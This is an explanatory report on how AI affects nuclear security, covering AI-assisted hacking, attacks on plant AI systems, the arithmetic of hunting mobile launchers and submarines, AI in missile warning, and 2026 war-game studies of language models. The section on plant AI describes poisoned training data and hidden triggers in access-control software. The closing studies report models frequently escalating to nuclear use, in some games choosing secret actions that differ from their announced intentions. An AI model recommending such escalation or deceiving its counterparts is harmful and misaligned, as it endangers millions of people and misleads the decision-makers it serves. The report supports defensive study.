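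AI is making attacks on other industries more common. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that in November the UK agency saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found the attacks faster and cheaper but not new, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

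No one appears to have publicly reported an AI-assisted cyberattack on a nuclear facility by then. This is weak reassurance, because operators and governments often keep security incidents quiet. The public learned of the drones near Borssele only eight months later, after a newspaper obtained the documents.

In the closest recent case, hackers linked to Iran disabled a small British power plant for four days in July 2026. *Iranian cyberattack on power plant was a 'warning shot'* (nuclear-news, 2026), a repost of a Times story, quotes an official who called the plant "a very small-scale site". Neither this account nor CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* describes the plant as nuclear. The attack shows that hackers can stop a power plant, but not that they could defeat a reactor's separate safety systems.

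That separation may weaken as plants become more connected. Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR) and the security company Dragos list growing connectivity, deepfakes and AI among the near-term threats to the industry. They expect demand for cloud computing and connected sensors to increase, and each connection gives hackers another possible way in. A plant that linked its control data to an outside AI service would gain better analysis, but it would have to be sure that nothing harmful could come back along the link.

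### False papers and flawed software

An attacker may find it easier to deceive a plant's suppliers than to break into the plant. Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) warn in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, which draws on a workshop of 23 experts in Vienna, that AI could make forged part certificates and messages impersonating trusted people more convincing. A plant might fit an untested valve because its forged certificate looked real. Software may detect some forgeries, but a buyer can guard against even a convincing one by asking the laboratory named on the certificate to confirm that it issued it, and by testing the valve. Similarly, an employee who receives a strange request from the boss can check it by calling back on a known number.

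The AI that a plant installs can itself be attacked, and the attack may be harder to notice than a conventional one. Sample and Eggers give the example of software that controls access to a building. A conventional cyberattack might stop the software working, which staff would soon notice, but an attack on the AI might make it accept a stranger as an employee while appearing to work normally. The flaw could come from the training data, or someone could have hidden it in the software before the plant received it, to take effect only under particular conditions.

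Researchers have demonstrated every AI attack on Sample and Eggers's list in academic settings. Sample and Eggers say that not all of these attacks would work in a real plant, and they rank none above ordinary cyber risks. A plant with poor passwords should therefore probably fix those first. To protect an AI system, the plant can keep a trusted copy, check that nobody has changed the system, and test it regularly with examples the supplier has never seen.

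Even AI used only for office work can create a risk. Staff may give it maintenance plans, supplier lists or drawings, and Case Lackner and Zarka point out that attackers can use AI to draw useful conclusions from large amounts of leaked data. Documents that are harmless individually might together reveal which supplier is easiest to impersonate.

### When automation makes a site more fragile

Automation makes a site more resilient if it adds a check whose failure doesn't disable the others, but it can make the site more fragile if it replaces existing checks or connects them.

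Suppose a site has two alarm systems, each out of action 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If they share software with a fault that disables both 0.5 per cent of the time, that rises to about 45 hours a year. Many plants might also buy the same product, so one bad update could affect all of them at once. Using different products limits this danger, but it costs more and makes training harder.

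Staff also lose skills they do not use. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, list this among the risks of AI in nuclear work, along with unexpected new kinds of failure. They think current plans for AI in the industry almost certainly reflect a vision of plants whose safety no longer depends on people. A guard who has responded to software alerts for five years may be slow to search camera screens when the software fails. Regular drills with the software switched off would maintain the skill and show how far it had declined.

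Dependence on suppliers is harder to avoid. A reactor may run for 60 years, while an AI company may withdraw a model after two or three years or change its behavior with an update. A foreign government might also order the company to end its service. In 2026, American satellite companies quickly cut off customers' access at a government's request. A plant can reduce the risk by running the software on its own computers and keeping a manual procedure as a backup, but it will then have to maintain more itself.

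### What does international law require?

The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which entered into force in 1987. It originally required states to protect civil nuclear material only during international transport, though it also made theft and certain other acts crimes. An amendment adopted in 2005 extended protection to nuclear facilities and to material inside a country. It also covers sabotage. As of April 2025, 165 parties had joined the convention but only 137 had accepted the amendment, according to Nilsson.

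The amendment contains 12 principles, which parties must apply as far as is reasonable and practicable. Nilsson thinks three are especially relevant to AI:

- A state must base protection on its current evaluation of the threat, which should now include attackers who use AI.
- Protection must have several layers, so a plant should not depend entirely on one program to recognise intruders.
- Quality assurance must give confidence that security measures work, which for AI means testing it before and after installation.

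The treaty does not mention AI or set specific requirements for computer security. It sets no limit on how often an alarm may fail and does not specify what suppliers must disclose about their software. No international inspectorate checks that states comply. The IAEA's guidance is voluntary, and as of April 2025 its computer security documents did not specifically address AI.

The amendment also excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, which fall under the law of war. If soldiers launched the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia and the store near Chernobyl, the treaty would not govern those attacks, whether or not the drones used AI.

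#### General principles or special rules?

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that its general duty to protect against current threats already covers a threat that nobody had heard of in 2005. Nilsson adds that revising a treaty takes so long that the technology might have moved on by the end. States began work on the amendment in 1999, and it did not enter into force until 2016.

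The case for special rules is that regulators cannot tell from general principles what to require. Sample and Eggers noted in 2020 that no existing cybersecurity standard explicitly covered the weaknesses of machine learning. Verma and Williams say that the nuclear industry is adopting AI quickly and largely without governance, although regulators recognise that governance is needed. The most significant guidance they found was a strategic plan from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which classifies levels of automation and describes what each might mean for oversight.

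Both arguments can be right, because they concern different levels of law. States could leave the treaty alone while the IAEA and national regulators write detailed rules beneath it. Nilsson also recommends reviewing the IAEA's guidance and including AI in its peer reviews. A regulator could, for example, require a plant to measure how often its software misses an intruder, report any update that changes that rate, and show that guards can manage without the software. General AI standards, such as those from the International Organization for Standardization, can help with management and testing, but they are voluntary and not written for nuclear plants.

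Regulators would also need to learn from failures at other plants. Verma and Williams propose a global observatory to track how the industry uses AI, and want people to declare when they use it in any nuclear work. This is difficult to do securely because operators would have to share faults that an attacker could exploit. Operators could give regulators the full details in confidence and publish only the general type of fault and how to fix it.

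## Can better sensors and autonomous weapons threaten retaliatory forces?

Drones can destroy nuclear bombers parked in the open, as Ukraine showed in June 2025. Mobile missiles are much harder to destroy because an attacker has to keep finding them, and submarines are harder still. Nothing on the public record suggests that any country could destroy nearly all of a major rival's nuclear weapons at once. AI might make such a strike more feasible by making sensors and weapons better and cheaper. But the defender can also use AI to hide its weapons, and some of the cheapest ways to hide them don't require AI.

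### What an attacker has to get right

States protect their retaliatory forces mainly by hardening, movement and concealment. A concrete silo can survive anything but a near-direct hit, a truck-mounted missile can move after a satellite has located it, and a submarine can stay hidden for months. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) adds building more weapons than an opponent can destroy in one attack and loosening control over who may launch them.

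Lieber and Press (2017) argue that the computer revolution has weakened hardening by making weapons more accurate, and concealment by improving remote sensing. Halving a warhead's miss distance has about the same effect on a hard target, such as a silo, as making the warhead eight times as powerful. A state can still launch its silo-based missiles on warning of an attack, but it risks acting on a false alarm.

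To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, and hit it. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, all four work only 81 per cent of the time, and an attack on 50 launchers would leave about nine intact. To raise the overall figure to 95 per cent, each step would have to work almost 99 per cent of the time. The attacker also has to strike the whole force within minutes, because any launcher that survives the first strikes can fire.

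### Where could the launcher be?

A launcher with a top speed of *v* could be anywhere in a circle around the place where someone last saw it:

area = π × (*v* × *t*)²

Here *t* is the time since the sighting. Doubling the delay makes the area four times as large. For a launcher that can drive at 60 km/h:

| Time since last sighting | Area to search | How such a delay might arise |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 700 sq km | a short gap between two satellites |
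| 30 minutes | about 2,800 sq km | the flight of a long-range missile |
| 48 minutes | about 7,200 sq km | 30 satellite passes a day |
| 4 hours | about 181,000 sq km | six satellite passes a day |
| 6 hours | about 407,000 sq km | a spell of thick cloud |

Planet's 21 SkySat satellites can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and the company plans to increase this to as many as 30 times a day (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). Darkness and cloud make the gaps between usable images longer.

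If one warhead could destroy any launcher within an area of 50 square kilometres, the attacker would need about 15 warheads to cover the 15-minute circle and more than 8,000 to cover the six-hour circle. The larger number is over five times what New START allowed each side to deploy, and it would destroy only one launcher.

Heavy trucks cannot cross swamps or steep hillsides, which reduces the area an attacker has to target. If a launcher can reach only a tenth of the six-hour circle, the number of warheads needed falls to about 800. Software could narrow the search further by learning which roads and hiding places the launchers tend to use. The United States has been working on this for years. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes a secret research effort to track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

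Decoys help the defender. If each of 50 launchers has four convincing decoys, the attacker must track 250 vehicles or risk ignoring a real launcher. Gaps in coverage make tracking harder, because the attacker has to identify the vehicles again after each one. A sample research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that pessimists have played down regular gaps of tens of minutes, in which launchers can move tens of kilometres unseen.

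Radar satellites work in darkness and through cloud. In an MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald (2021) simulated constellations of them hunting for launchers. Tracking the launchers required at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the tracking. Li reached a similar conclusion about a proposed American radar system in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), but did not think China's missiles were sure to survive, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

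These calculations also assume that the launcher has left its base. In peacetime, many launchers may be in garrisons at known locations, where a surprise attack would require no tracking.

### Fifty launchers

Now give the attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of the 50 launchers. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent. On average, two or three launchers would survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying every one, the attacker would need a 99.8 per cent chance against each.

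In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because the attacker would use the same satellites, software and data links against every launcher. Suppose the system has a 90 per cent chance of working well, in which case it destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, and a 10 per cent chance of being fooled by the defender, in which case that probability falls to 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but the chance of destroying all 50 launchers rises to 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.99^50). If the defender fools the system, about 20 launchers survive.

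Shared failures therefore make both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely. An attacker would struggle to estimate the odds in advance. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that nobody can rehearse an attack on all of a rival's real forces. A defender can reduce the danger by keeping several kinds of weapon, since a method that exposes trucks may not expose submarines.

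### Bombers in the open

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Its agents had smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near the bases. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. Two American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Satellite images showed wrecked bombers at two of the bases. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire.

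Autonomy had a secondary role. According to Ukraine's security service, people piloted the drones remotely, and software flew a drone along a planned route when it lost its signal. The software helped with the last of the four steps, hitting the target. The other three were easy because the bombers stood at known bases, visible to satellites, and a small explosive charge can wreck an aircraft full of fuel.

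A submarine on patrol has none of these weaknesses because its position is secret, it keeps moving, and a small drone that found it would still need a weapon able to break its hull. Submarines in port and launchers in their garrisons are more like the bombers. The attack also took about 18 months to prepare and would be harder to repeat now that Russia knows the method.

Ukraine did not attack Russia's silos, mobile launchers or submarines, so Russia could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack. Russia did not respond to Ukraine's strikes with nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* lists Ukraine's strikes on targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces among recent attacks that the risk of nuclear retaliation failed to prevent. The strikes support Trinkunas and Lin's concern that conventional weapons make nuclear forces easier to attack, although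 damaging some bombers is a much smaller provocation than trying to disarm a country.

### Why the ocean still hides submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009 (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*).

Stefanick also explains why searching takes so long. A searcher looking for a stationary object can sweep the sea in strips, as if mowing a lawn, and will have covered all of it after some time *T*. But a moving submarine may wander into a strip that the searcher has already covered. If it moves at random, the chance of finding it by time *t* is

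1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

This reaches 95 per cent after about 3*T* and 99 per cent after 4.6*T*, but never 100 per cent.

An undersea drone that travels at 10 km/h and detects every submarine within 5 kilometres on either side would cover 100 square kilometres an hour. It would need more than 11 years to sweep 10 million square kilometres, and American submarines have several times that area available. A navy would need about 12,500 such drones to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine within 10 million square kilometres in a day. These figures understate the difficulty because they assume perfect detection and no false alarms.

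Real sensors must classify sounds as submarines or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. If operators make them more sensitive, false alarms increase, and the tracking software starts combining unrelated noises into tracks of submarines that don't exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, the software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Better AI can extract more information from the data, but it cannot recover a signal that the ocean has scrambled.

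#### Sensor fusion and undersea drones

Those who expect the oceans to become transparent rely on sensor fusion, the combining of weak evidence from many instruments. Sonar might pick up a faint sound, a magnetic sensor might register a steel hull nearby, and a radar satellite might detect a slight disturbance on the surface. In 2020, *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warned that the task of countering new detection methods "may be insuperable". An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s.

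Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim a system of this kind could cut enemy submarines' survival rate to 5 per cent. It also cites two RUSI analysts, who point out that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors. The system would presumably also need extensive data on each submarine's sound.

Sanchez (2026) is more sceptical in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, the most recent detailed study. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI for passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve detection. Sanchez calls this improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Warming seas may also make submarines harder to detect. In simulations for *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), warming water shortened the range at which navies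 can hear submarines in most of the areas studied.

Drones could still threaten a submarine by following it after something else has found it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that slow drones are hard for a submarine to hear, and that a submarine using active sonar to look for them gives away its own position. But a drone's passive sonar shows only the direction of a sound. To work out the distance, the drone has to manoeuvre faster than the submarine or share data with other drones, and their transmissions may reveal them. Most drones also lack the endurance for a patrol lasting months. Stefanick therefore thinks reliable covert trailing by drones is unlikely for the next decade or two.

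The threat to submarines also depends on where they patrol. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's undersea drones were a growing challenge, especially in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. American missile submarines can avoid such places. Russia and China keep their missile submarines closer to home. American submarines could try to follow them out of port, but Russia and China can protect them there with sensors, mines and aircraft.

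A defender can use the same sensors to find submarines that are hunting its own. If an attack submarine takes an average of 30 days to find its target, and the defender's seabed sensors take an average of 10 days to find the attack submarine, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of detecting first. New sensors are also easier to install and repair near home than in a rival's waters. But this advantage is not guaranteed. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean.

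### Missile defence, the other half of a disarming strike

An attacker with missile defences does not have to destroy every launcher on the ground. Suppose each of the 50 launchers carries one warhead, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and interceptors stop 80 per cent of the warheads that are launched. Each launcher then has only a 1 per cent chance of landing a warhead. If the outcomes are independent, the interceptors raise the chance that no warhead lands from 8 per cent to about 61 per cent (0.99^50).

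A defence that could not cope with a full attack might therefore cope with what was left after a first strike. This is why a rival may see it as preparation for war even if its owner wants it only for protection. Submarines again make the attacker's job much harder. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If one escaped and fired all of them, a defence that stopped 80 per cent of warheads would let about 40 through, and even one that stopped 99 per cent would let through two on average.

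The defender must also tell real warheads from decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. Machine learning could help, but it needs data on the decoys, and a rival can hide them or stage misleading tests. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system, costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Russia is also developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles and underwater drones to get round such defences.

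### The case that AI will make a first strike affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, Pimpale thinks, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country well ahead in AI could then build several huge systems at once:

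- radar and laser satellites to find launchers and submarines
- undersea drones to follow the submarines
- tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit
- missiles accurate enough to destroy silos with small warheads, so that an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions and leaders would be less reluctant to order it

The attacker could also fire missiles from submarines on a low trajectory, covering 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. A launcher driving at 60 km/h could travel only 10 kilometres in that time, so it would be somewhere within an area of about 300 square kilometres when the warhead arrived.

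This argument is stronger than the claim that AI will detect everything, because it explains how a country could afford enough sensors to close the gaps. A tenfold saving would cut the cost of MacDonald's radar satellites to tens of billions of dollars, which a superpower could pay.

The argument works less well for missile defence. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. Pimpale then imagines the interceptor costing $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would only make the two weapons cost the same, before the other side added decoys.

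The evidence doesn't easily support even a tenfold saving. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 per cent of their costs, which is a two- to threefold saving. For a tenfold saving, manufacturing and launch costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that parts would get cheaper too, since much of their price pays for design and testing. That is plausible for a satellite instrument that sells for $100,000 and contains a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware, but less so for fuel, metal and launch crews.

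Submarines are also hard to detect. Radar can sometimes detect a submarine's wake on the surface, but Stefanick finds no evidence that this works reliably for submarines moving slowly at great depth. Pimpale suggests that lasers could find submarines down to 200 metres. But even in clear water that absorbed half the light every 25 metres, only about one part in 65,000 would survive the trip down and back if the submarine reflected all the light that reached it, and it would reflect less than that.

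### The case that deterrence will survive

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, give the fullest reply to this kind of argument. They accept that AI will improve tracking but expect the country being tracked to respond. It could put netting over roads, build decoys, drive its launchers faster or jam sensors. To protect its submarines, it could play recordings of submarines underwater. In a crisis it could also attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage, although that would be provocative. Many of these measures are cheap and simple, so a country would not need to match its rival's AI to use them.

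AI can also help to hide forces. It could plan irregular routes for launchers, make decoys behave more realistically, or help a submarine's crew notice a pursuer. Fetter and Sankaran add that large constellations of small satellites could make communications and attack warning harder to destroy. These constellations would use the same technology as the attacker's and benefit from much of the same cost savings.

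Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argue that a president might not dare to strike first. Even if an AI system appeared to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, a president who ordered an attack would risk their own country's largest cities if the system was wrong. The calculation for 50 launchers shows why a small doubt matters so much, and a defender can create doubt more easily than it can guarantee that its weapons will survive.

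The two sides disagree most about speed. Pimpale thinks a lagging country could not afford to keep up, because each new silo might cost it more than the weapon that destroys it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect large military systems to take years to build, which gives rivals time to adapt, but Lalwani concedes that a very rapid take-off in AI could change that. Even then, the leading country would have to build and launch its satellites and interceptors, and other countries would see many of the launches. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is therefore more convincing for the next decade or so than for a world in which AI can design and mass-produce weapons within months.

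### Fear comes before the capability

Governments tend to react to what a rival might build, because waiting for proof that their deterrent has failed would leave them too late to respond. New submarines take many years to build, so leaders who expect a threat in 2035 have to order them well before then. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles, and warned that states would build more nuclear weapons to offset better tracking.

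China is on course to increase its warheads from roughly 600 to around 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Fear of American sensors and missile defences would help explain the increase, but so would a wish to match the United States, and warhead numbers alone cannot show which matters more.

Dispersing existing forces is quicker than building new ones. *Discretion Assured* (Withington, 2022) describes how Russia would send its mobile missiles into the countryside in times of tension, protected by electronic warfare units. This makes the missiles much harder to destroy, but from a satellite it may look like preparation for an attack. If a rival believes it can track the launchers only while they are in their garrisons, it has a reason to strike before they leave.

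Governments can also put their forces on higher alert, and those that doubt their deterrent may take more risks with AI, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts.

Countries can cause some of this fear unintentionally. The satellites that China and the United States are launching to find ships and guide conventional weapons can also look for missile launchers. In a conventional war, American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines might come close to China's missile submarines, and Chinese commanders could not be sure which type the Americans were hunting.

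## Does AI in warning and command make nuclear use by mistake more likely?

A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack may plan to launch them on warning, so it needs warnings it can trust. AI could make false alarms rarer and help officers recognise a faulty sensor. It could also make people too ready to believe an alarm, or cause the same mistake in checks that should be independent. Armed forces keep most of their error rates secret, so outsiders cannot say which effect is larger. They can still use simple arithmetic to identify where the danger is, and the result is a strong reason to keep machines out of the launch decision.

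### From the sensor to the leader

Infrared satellites usually give the first warning of a missile attack by detecting the heat of rocket engines. Computers estimate the missiles' paths, and some minutes later ground radars may detect the missiles too. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals come from a real attack. If they think so, senior commanders brief the leader and set out the possible responses. If the leader orders a launch, the order is sent in code to the crews, who check that it is genuine before they fire. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so a country that wants to launch before then has to complete all these steps in that time.

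AI can do very different jobs along the way:

| Job | What the software might do | How it could contribute to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predict when a part will fail | A radar or data link breaks down during a crisis |
| Communications | Detect intruders on the network | A false message gets through, or a genuine one does not |
| Sensor fusion | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | One false input distorts the whole picture |
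| Warning assessment | Filter out false missile tracks | Officers accept a false alarm that the filter let through |
| Options for leaders | Draft responses and predict a rival's reaction | A cautious option never reaches the leader |
| Launch | Fire without asking anyone | Nobody can stop a false alarm |

Maintenance is the least worrying use, since an engineer can check a prediction by inspecting the part. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists maintenance and planning as areas where AI could make operations more efficient. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the Precipice* (2026) includes a paper that advocates using AI to make American nuclear command more resilient while people keep meaningful control.

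The United States is also working on sensor fusion and warning assessment. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

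Governments have been clearest about human control over the decision to launch. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having promised some form of human control. That count includes Russia, but *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says Russia has made no such pledge.

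Governments have disclosed far less about the other jobs. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on the cybersecurity of nuclear command. But AI could also enter nuclear command indirectly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network that uses AI to sort and analyse information from every kind of battlefield. Software built for conventional war could then shape what nuclear commanders see.

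### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, but also raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there will be one attack and 100 false alarms on average. An alarm is therefore real only about 1 per cent of the time:

chance that an alarm is real = (*a* × *d*) / (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

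where *a* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the daily chance of a false alarm. These figures are invented, but the result is similar whenever attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

If AI cut false alarms to 1 day in 10,000, only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real, but there would be a false alarm every 27 years instead of every 2.7 years. Officers could undo this large gain in safety by trusting the better system too much. If they wrongly accepted 1 in 100 of the old system's false alarms, they would make that mistake once in 274 years on average. If they accepted 1 in 5 of the new system's false alarms, they would make it once in 137 years. In Sandia's experiments, people often failed to notice a computer's errors, which suggests that this is a real risk.

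A second warning system helps much more, provided it fails for different reasons. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and officers act only if both raise the alarm:

| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% |
| Two alarms, with unrelated failures | 91% |
| Two alarms, when 1% of each system's false alarms have a shared cause | 47% |
| Two alarms, when 10% have a shared cause | 9% |
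| Two alarms, when every false alarm has a shared cause | 1% |

Waiting for both alarms would raise the chance of missing a real attack only from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. But even a small overlap between the systems' failures removes much of the benefit.

AI can easily create such an overlap. A satellite and a radar use different physics, but the same program might interpret data from both, or two programs might have been trained on the same faulty data. Sensor fusion can also create an overlap if software uses the satellite's alarm to decide which faint radar echoes to take seriously, because the radar then no longer provides an independent check. A hacker who wanted to start a war between two other countries would also find one shared program easier to deceive than two separate systems.

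An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. If the daily chance of an attack rises to 1 in 100, a single alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time. But leaders have to estimate that chance and can be badly wrong. If they think it is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will be 91 per cent sure of an alarm that has only a 9 per cent chance of being real. AI that exaggerated a rival's hostility in intelligence summaries could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous, even if the AI had no connection to the warning system.

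### The alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a computer error and did not report an attack to the leadership. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

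AI might have helped Petrov. Agahi suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. But a program trained without examples of such a reflection might have made the same mistake as the satellites.

Petrov also used knowledge of how an enemy would behave, which is harder to teach a machine. Missile tests provide many examples of what a launch looks like, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that nobody has training data on fighting a nuclear war. Petrov's reasoning could have been wrong, since a real attack could have begun with a few missiles. The radar was valuable because it did not depend on that reasoning.

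### Does faster analysis give leaders more time?

In a hypothetical attack, a missile will land in 30 minutes. Detection and assessment take 12 minutes, and sending the orders and launching take 10, which leaves the leader eight minutes to decide. If AI halves the time for detection and assessment, the leader has 14 minutes. Officers could use the extra six minutes to seek confirmation from another source.

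James Johnson argues that AI will leave people less time to decide, because armed forces will act on its output sooner and their rivals will do the same. Johnson's fictional "2030 Flash War", adapted from an earlier article in War on the Rocks, begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. Each side's software classifies the other's actions as aggression and recommends a stronger response. This leads to a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours, though even on that timeline the leaders have up to two days to call each other. The story illustrates how escalation might happen but is no evidence that it is likely.

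The speed problem has already occurred in finance. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. The market recovered, but the damage from a nuclear strike would be harder to reverse.

Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different stages of a conflict. Once missiles are in the air, their flight time sets the deadline, and better software cannot shorten it. Before launch, the pace depends on how quickly each side acts. If both sides analyse the battlefield twice as fast and act immediately, neither gains any time to think. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, adds that decisions could speed up so much that people have to rely on AI to keep up.

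Governments can write procedures that protect the time AI saves, for example by requiring officers to spend it on a check that does not use the same software. They could gain far more time by giving up plans to launch on warning, since a leader who intends to wait for proof of an attack does not have to decide within 30 minutes.

### War games between language models

A large language model could influence a crisis by drafting the options that a leader sees, so researchers have put models in charge of countries in simulated games to see what they choose. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in games between invented countries, occasionally to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a game about the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Developers have since replaced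 those models, and researchers repeated the exercise with newer ones in 2026.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player was told.

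At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. The accident rule caused two of these wars, and Gemini chose the third. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time.

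GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline. Still, a model that looks cautious in a test without time pressure may behave very differently in a crisis.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models with multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. About half of the scenarios dealt with escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

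These results are closer to Payne's than they look, because each of Payne's games contained about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance at each choice would have to be about 9 per cent. The rest of the difference could come from the rules. Payne's games always ended with a winner, so a losing model could gain by gambling.

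*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the third study from 2026, shows how much the setting matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. In two of the scenarios, three Claude models launched 52 times in 180 runs in English but only five times in 180 runs in Japanese. Several other models launched almost every time in any language. Results for GPT-5.2 in the three studies could hardly differ more:

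| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | under 2% of answers |

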